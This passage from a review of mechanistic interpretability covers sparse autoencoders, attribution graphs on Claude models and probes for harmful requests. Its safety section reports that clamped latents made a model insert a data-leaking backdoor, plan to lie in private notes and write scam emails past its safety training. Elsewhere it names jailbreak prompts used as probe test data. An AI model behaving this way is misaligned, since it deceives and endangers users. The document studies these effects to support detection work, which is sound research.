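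A high score for recovered loss can be very misleading, as the GPT-4 result shows. The score compares the autoencoder with setting the residual stream's activations to zero, which damages a model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 12.00 when its activations are set to zero. An autoencoder that brings the loss back to 2.18 has recovered 98.2 percent, but the remaining 0.18 is a large increase for a language model. (OpenAI reported the percentage, but the losses here are invented.) Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. With their autoencoder in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. On that measure, the autoencoder's 16 million latents left out much of what made GPT-4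 better than its predecessors.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope so that other researchers could trace circuits across all the layers of a model. Most earlier work on modern models had covered one layer at a time, often in a model that outsiders could not inspect, and few academic groups could afford to train their own autoencoders. Training Gemma Scope took more than 20 percent of the computing power used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google followed it with Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

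### Labelling and testing latents

The latents of a trained autoencoder have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, guess what they have in common, and then test the guess. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The latent missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

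These observations show only when the latent is active, so the team also changed its value. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team held latents at a high value during text generation, the output matched the latents' labels. These results are good evidence for the labels, because an autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them.

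The team said they had picked examples such as Arabic script because they were easy to analyse. To assess typical latents, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using samples from the full range of activation strengths. On a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had a larger Claude model write an explanation for each of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use the explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were again significantly better for latents. Both comparisons partly address the complaint that interpretability researchers show only their best cases.

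High automated interpretability scores do not establish that an autoencoder's latents reflect something the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights, they found many latents for single tokens and others they could not make sense of, and concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. People could see that difference, but automated scoring may miss it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding in its title, which makes a high automated score weak evidence unless experiments on the model's behaviour support it.

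The best-known experiment of this kind used a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. To clamp the latent to a chosen value, the researchers split each of the model's activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed only this latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. When they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

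Templeton and colleagues usually had to push latents beyond their normal range to get an interesting effect. They suspected this was because related latents normally fire together, and they were changing only one. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the model as expected, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

A latent for errors in code is stronger evidence, because raising and lowering it both changed the model's output in ways that fit the label. It fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, and on faults as different as a misspelt variable and a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers clamped it high on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

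Latents could also show intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude 3 Sonnet answers Sacramento. The five latents that mattered most to this answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers found them by estimating each latent's effect on the answer, not by how strongly it activated, which would have ranked the Lakers latent only 70th. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same procedure found nothing informative on some other prompts.

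### Latents related to safety

The Claude 3 Sonnet study reported latents for insecure code, software backdoors, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, scam emails and biological weapons. Clamping several of them to high values produced the matching behaviour. The backdoor latent made the model write code that opened a port and sent the user's input to it, and the secrecy latent made it plan in its private notes to lie to the user. The scam latent could make it write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do because of its safety training.

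In one experiment that suggested a practical use for latents, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this while the word is still in its input, but the model replied that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and replied that it could not really forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

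Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading too much into these findings. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will have some representation of betrayal, and a model can represent lying without lying to users. Clamping can force a model into behaviour that its training taught it to resist, so the results do not show what it would do without clamping. The researchers thought it would be more useful to study when such latents become active, which they had not yet done. They also said the work did not show that any latent was useful for safety, only that many looked as if they might be. In a brief comparison, the latents outperformed probes built from the same few examples in most cases, but the researchers left open whether this advantage would matter in practice.

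### Missing, split and absorbed features

Olah's plan needed a complete set of features, and the 34-million-latent autoencoder fell far short. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of around a billion live latents. They thought they might be missing orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) similarly suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents.

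Adding more latents may not remove all the error. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to how error falls as autoencoders grow, and the curves fitted much better when they levelled off above zero. For an autoencoder with 32 active latents, their formula gives a minimum error of about 0.2, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. They had not expected a minimum above zero, and one explanation they offered is that activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. They also found that larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

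Increasing the number of latents also changes the ones already found. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder became two in the next size and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it can reveal distinctions that researchers might not think to look for. In the one-layer transformer, an autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third, which the researchers could not explain at first, responded mostly to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

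Splitting makes it unclear which version of a feature is the real one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover and a smaller one summarises. On this view the exact size matters little, because a smaller dictionary is still correct but less detailed. However, in the worked example above, the penalty would favour the combined latent C even if the model had only the features A and B, provided they often occurred together in the proportions 3 to 4. A researcher would then report a third feature that the model does not have. Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that wide autoencoders use some of their capacity on common combinations of features instead of new ones.

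Absorption is a related fault that arises when one feature implies another. If "dog" and "animal" are features at right angles, a sentence about a dog might contain both at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with a sparsity penalty of 2. A single dog latent pointing halfway between the features reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2, as long as the animal latent is inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that increasing absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect, so training encourages it. The resulting animal latent appears to detect animals in general but does not activate for dogs. A latent used to detect deception could have similar hidden exceptions.

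Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the idea of an ideal set more directly. Leask first inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller dictionary had missed features. Leask then trained a new autoencoder on the latent directions of an existing one and found that many of the existing latents were not basic units, because they broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. These results show that researchers cannot find a model's true list of features just by making the autoencoder bigger, though they do not prove that no such list exists. Leask recommended looking for other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

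### Reconstruction scores and usefulness

Researchers improved sparse autoencoders mainly by seeking better reconstruction with fewer active latents, because they could measure both. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues listed this problem among their limitations, because they could study in detail how to reduce the loss without knowing whether a lower loss brought them closer to understanding the model.

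An autoencoder can get better at reconstructing activations without becoming easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct all of them perfectly, but nobody would learn anything from it. The evidence at realistic sizes points the same way, though less dramatically. The gated autoencoders of Rajamanoharan and colleagues reconstructed activations clearly better than standard ones, but people in a blind comparison found the two kinds of latents about equally easy to interpret, with a small difference in favour of the gated ones that could have been chance. Human raters also saw little difference between the latents of gated, TopK and threshold autoencoders.

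OpenAI's team also checked whether any single latent could predict the answers to each of 61 classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and language. Larger autoencoders generally scored better, but the test depends on people guessing in advance which features a model should have. Explanations of latents were hard to score too. An earlier automated method gave a high score to the explanation "stop" for a unit that responded to the word only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation covered every real case, and the method hardly penalised false positives. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as latents became more specific. They reported that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single clear meaning.

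A practical test would avoid some of these difficulties, since a method that catches more harmful requests than other methods is useful whether or not its latents are the model's true features. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope with a list of open problems written by Neel Nanda. The list still contained ambitious questions, such as whether autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model and how Gemma 2 adds numbers. It also had a heading for improving performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines", where Nanda proposed detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training and comparing latents with ordinary steering vectors.

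## Attribution graphs on a production model

Sparse autoencoders could list the concepts that seemed to be active inside a model, but could not show how the model got from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which Anthropic published in March 2025, described a way to trace some of those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published the same month, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features caused other features and the model's output on a single prompt.

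### Building a graph

An autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so researchers can substitute the transcoder for the layer. Anthropic calls the transcoder's sparsely active units "features", although they are only candidates for the concepts the model uses.

The Anthropic team used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

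a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) · a(1) + D(2→l) · a(2) + … + D(l→l) · a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, E(l) is the encoder, and a(l) is the list of feature strengths. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The decoders D use features from layer l and all earlier layers to compute ŷ(l), the prediction of the MLP's output at layer l. Training minimizes the sum of the prediction error across all layers and a penalty that grows with each feature's strength and the combined length of its decoder vectors.

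Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a single cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country blank, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer.

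The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its predictions were imperfect, and errors in early layers affected later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a separate copy of the model for each prompt, adding an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differed from the real MLP output. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text reads from every other, and the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in range. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms restore everything the transcoder missed.

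With these parts fixed, each feature's effect on the input of a later feature is a simple product. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,l)ᵀ · J(l→t) · e(t), summed over the layers l from s up to the one before t

Here a(s) is the strength of s, d(s,l) is the direction s writes at layer l, and e(t) is the direction t reads. J(l→t) describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry the signal from layer l to t.

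Suppose s and t are at the same position and no attention head is involved, so J changes nothing. Feature s has strength 4 and writes (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0, 0.25) at the next, while t reads the direction (1, 2). The weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the edge is 4 × 1 = 4. The edges into a feature always add up to its input, so if another feature contributes −1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to t is 3. If that is above the threshold, t becomes active with strength 3.

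Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, scale the weights so that those entering each node sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output. If one feature supplies 40 percent of a second feature's input, and the second supplies half of the output's, the path through them has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If A is the matrix of scaled weights, the sum over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

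The researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered, so the team treated them as a single unit. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

The finished graph describes the altered copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and observe the effect on later features and the output. Tests of one feature's direct effect on the next are almost certain to succeed, because with frozen attention that effect follows from the calculation itself. Effects two or more steps away, and especially changes in the model's answer, are much better evidence.

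### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigns "Austin" a probability of 98 percent. It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the active features by their role in this prompt. The "capital" group contained features for the English word and for the same idea in other languages. The "Texas" group contained features for various topics connected with the state, including its law and government. A "say Austin" group raised the probability of that answer, and one of its features usually responded to landmarks in central Texas. The graph connected the groups as follows:

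1. "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activated the "Texas" features.
2. Separately, "capital" features activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raised the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
4. A weaker shortcut ran from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

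When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features switched off while the "say a capital" features stayed largely active. The model's most likely answers became Albany, at 34 percent, and Sacramento, at 33 percent, so it was still naming state capitals, but no longer the capital of Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

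They also replaced the intermediate step. They ran similar prompts about other places, such as Oakland, collected the features that took the place of "Texas", and put them into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the originals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Multiplier on their strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
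| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are the best evidence for the two-step account, because the answer followed whichever place the researchers inserted even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The swaps do not rule out the memorised link, which appears in the graph as the shortcut, and those to places outside the United States worked only with unnaturally strong features. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet had found that a California feature was among those that mattered to a similar question. The attribution graph also showed how features were connected, so the researchers could predict which ones would switch off when they suppressed others.

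### Planning a rhyme

In one rhyming couplet, Haiku's features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its most likely next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

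The researchers then changed the features at the line break:

- With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model ended the nearly finished line with "habit" 95 percent of the time.
- When they made the same change and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words leading up to it.
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model rewrote the whole line and ended it with "green" in 73 percent of samples. One version was "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".
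- In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70 percent of cases.

Adding the "green" feature had an effect only at the line break. If the feature simply made the word more likely, it should have worked at least as well near the end of the line, so this result is good evidence of planning. However, the researchers multiplied features by 10 or 15 in these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence of how strongly a plan normally affects the line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems, or Haiku does not always plan.

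### Two-digit addition

Haiku correctly answers 95 when given "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, two main paths run in parallel. One uses features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

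Ameisen and colleagues called the feature for last digits a lookup table feature, and explained why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Before its threshold is applied, a feature's input is a sum, h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, where a and b are the two numbers being added. It follows that:

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose a single feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and activates when the total passes a threshold. To detect every pair that adds up to 5, it must activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions from these two pairs are the same, taken together, as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter pairs must also pass the threshold. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in general in one step from the two numbers. The model can do it in two steps, by recognising particular combinations and then grouping the ones that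 share an answer.

The interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disabled the last-digit path and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advised against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

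When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not what the graph shows. The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the original sum, because nobody had designed the citation as a test of addition.

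Addition also gave the researchers an unusual chance to check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. Their earlier guesses, based on ordinary text, had often been wrong. For example, they had thought the feature for 6 plus 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer subjects, such as kinds of harmful request, are probably even less reliable, and nobody can check them this way.

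### What carried over from modular addition

Like the small network that added modulo 113, Haiku combines several partial answers, and the path that computes the last digit adds modulo 10. In work published at about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models arrange numbers in a helix, with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They concluded that the models add partly by rotating along this helix, much as the small network does. Researchers could therefore look in much larger models for the kind of structure found in the small network.

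The explanation of Haiku is less complete than that of the toy model. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient to produce the model's answers, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that the text is about mathematics. Haiku also uses features that do not fit a description in waves, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, and it estimates the size of the sum, which would have no meaning in clock arithmetic.

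Some of the difference may come from the tool. In a report on attempts to replicate the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, wrote that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. A transcoder can turn a smooth helix into a table of separate cases and still predict the outputs correctly. It is therefore unclear how much of the lookup table is Haiku's own method and how much the transcoder created.

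### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a model's most likely next token stayed the same when a transcoder replaced its MLP layers without any error terms. In an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, it stayed the same in 50 percent of cases. The tested tokens were harder than average to predict, since the test excluded those that the model got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Haiku's transcoder would probably have done worse, because its prediction error was 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model's.

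Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers had rarely published such a success rate, and doing so partly answers the complaint that they showed only their best cases. The figure is generous, because the team chose the prompts and counted it as a success if they learned something interesting about a small part of the mechanism. They described the published case studies as a biased sample and as proof only that certain mechanisms exist.

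Many of the failures involved attention. Given a passage in which the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally and then mentions "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Researchers had explained this in two-layer models four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

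Error terms can also hide the computation that researchers want to study. One prompt asked for malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The transcoder had seen little such text in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange inputs.

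Attribution graphs omit inactive features, but sometimes the explanation depends on them. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Each graph also covers only one prompt. The joint report calls graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Graphs are hard to combine because features are often very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They had more success with weights that do not depend on the prompt. Within the 10,000 addition problems, most of the strong connections between features made sense. Outside such a narrow area, many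 strong connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together.

### Open tools and work on attention

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, built an open-source version of the method. It first supported small Gemma and Llama models, and later a Qwen model. Users could also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia, and had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint report.

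The replications found the same kinds of structure. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The company Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a suitable number. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number near 11, while others did so regardless of the first year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The behaviours that researchers could study in these small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, which supports the case for working on production models.

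The tools now need less compute and work on more kinds of models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a Gemma 3 model that processes images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and compares each group with a random set of the same size from the same layers.

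In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dealt with part of the attention problem. An attention head scores each earlier position by combining the residual stream there with the stream at the current position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ), plus terms for offsets and errors

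Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the strengths and directions of the features at the current position, bⱼ and gⱼ are those at the earlier position, and the head's weights determine W. The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend where it did.

In the Aunt Sally passage, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Reversing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads made Haiku predict common aunts' names instead. On the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. Their graph suggested that this feature came partly from features for 1945 as the year the war ended.

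To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, but this made effects that pass through MLP layers nonlinear. The research group OpenMOSS kept the transcoders and added an interpretable replacement for attention. Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Tests of faithfulness

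A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly but compute it differently from the layer itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by removing features from the original model and measuring the effect on later features. Across 20 prompts, effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same change to the original model and to its altered copy. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to effects a few layers ahead, but a poor one to exact effects further on.

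*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, identifies a more specific fault. In a toy model with a known circuit for computing a logical formula, cross-layer transcoders could replace a calculation in several steps with a set of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation still matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model had produced it.

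The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. It depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a transcoder can use one feature for each step, each writing a direction of length 1, for a total length of 2. It can also use a single feature that detects A and writes both B and C directly. If each direction has length 1, their combined length is √2, or about 1.4. This shortcut has a smaller penalty, so training can favour it even when the model takes both steps. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in the Copenhagen prompt, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other in the original model, but the graph shows no such exchange.

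This fault is more likely to hide an intermediate step than to invent one, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the step through Texas, which the swaps also confirmed in the original model. It is a bigger problem for anyone using a graph to show that a model did not reason about something, because the graph may omit a step the model took.

Better agreement on outputs does not solve the problem. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a small Qwen model predicted the same next token as the original in 98.7 percent of cases on the prompts for its task, far above the 50 percent that Anthropic measured on more varied and difficult text. Both figures measure whether the models' answers match, not whether the models reach them the same way. The joint report describes training a transcoder to match GPT-2's output more closely. This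 narrowed the gap between the replacement's predictions and GPT-2's, but the share of influence in the graphs that could be traced to input words, rather than to error terms, fell slightly.

One proposed remedy, called Jacobian matching, is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input the way the original layer does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a way to encourage the transcoder to follow a procedure more similar to the layer's. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the partial coverage of these circuits among the method's limits.

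### Ambitious aims and partial explanations

Lindsey and colleagues said their goal was to reverse-engineer how language models work. Ameisen and colleagues eventually wanted a map of interpretable parts whose connections hold on every input, and acknowledged that a graph for one prompt falls short of that. Both teams had ambitious aims but accepted partial results along the way. They called the method a stepping stone and expected to replace it.

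The Anthropic team judged their method by what it discovered, as one might judge a microscope, whereas pragmatic work would have started with a practical problem and measured progress on it. They argued that simpler tools such as linear probes can test a hypothesis, but that coming up with one is often harder. Casper had made a similar point in his criticism of toy problems. Many of the findings surprised the Anthropic team, but they had not written down their guesses in advance or compared the method with others in a blind test.

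Anthropic's researchers were also cautious about using the graphs for safety. They had traced the effects of a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, but they wrote that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. With these papers, Anthropic moved to studying a production model but did not adopt a practical measure of success.

Others soon used the graphs for measurable tasks. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the graphs of individual reasoning steps that distinguish sound from faulty reasoning. In the joint report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed hiding knowledge in models and testing which tools could uncover it. They also suggested timing how long researchers take to correctly explain an unfamiliar behaviour with and without each tool.

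## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

While Anthropic's researchers were tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, other groups were comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Four studies published between October 2024 and March 2025 tested both on removing knowledge from a model, steering it and detecting concepts in its activations. The simpler methods nearly always did at least as well.

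Researchers had good reason to expect probes built on sparse autoencoder latents to detect concepts in new kinds of data better than ordinary linear probes. A linear probe gives a weight to each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so it can pick up patterns that hold in its training data only by chance. If all the harmful prompts in a training set end in a full stop, the probe may learn to rely on full stops and miss harmful prompts that end differently. A probe that uses only a few latents, each standing for a readable concept such as violence, should be less likely to rely on such spurious correlations.

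### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of this hypothesis. They were on the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope, and they had put much of their effort into autoencoders. With no list of a model's true features to check against, they reasoned that a tool that would one day help detect deception should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in messages to a chatbot because it had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability and seemed to suit autoencoders.

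A message counted as harmful if the user wanted help causing harm, whether or not the model would refuse. The team trained the probes on one set of messages and tested them on an out-of-distribution set that differed in several ways. Some harmful messages included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safety training. Other messages would otherwise have counted as harmful but came with an instruction that made them harmless.

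| | Training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, ordinary ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, internal chat data, harmless requests that look toxic |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", two role-playing prompts, a suffix designed to defeat safety training | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker known as Pliny |
| Harmless versions | Count the words in the text; ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
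| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless versions test whether a probe has learned to detect more than alarming words. For example, a request to count the words in a dangerous question contains the whole question but is safe to answer.

Smith and colleagues trained the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ordinary linear probe, which they called dense because it uses the whole activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and more than 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

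A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on five or more latents came much closer, and one on about 20 classified new messages similar to the training data almost perfectly. The 20-latent probe did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the dense probe's performance barely dropped. This was the opposite of what the hypothesis had predicted.

The team suspected that the Gemma Scope autoencoders had missed features specific to conversations, because their training data contained no replies from the chat model. To improve the results, they trained new autoencoders on conversations and, separately, continued training the old ones on conversations. They also reset some latents to make room for new features and added some of the probes' training prompts to the autoencoders' training data. Training on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense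 probe, with little difference between the variants.

Part of the remaining gap came from information that the autoencoders had discarded. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. On the latter, the probe ranked about one pair of messages in 20 incorrectly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 before. Further training on conversations reduced the out-of-distribution drop only to 0.039.

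The dense probe scored nearly perfectly, so the latent probe could at best have matched it. A harder task might have left the latent probe more room to score higher. Smith and colleagues had been prepared to count a near tie as encouraging if the latent probe worked differently.

They also used the latents to improve the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. This helped the dense probes, which would presumably have learned those differences from the original data and done worse on new data.

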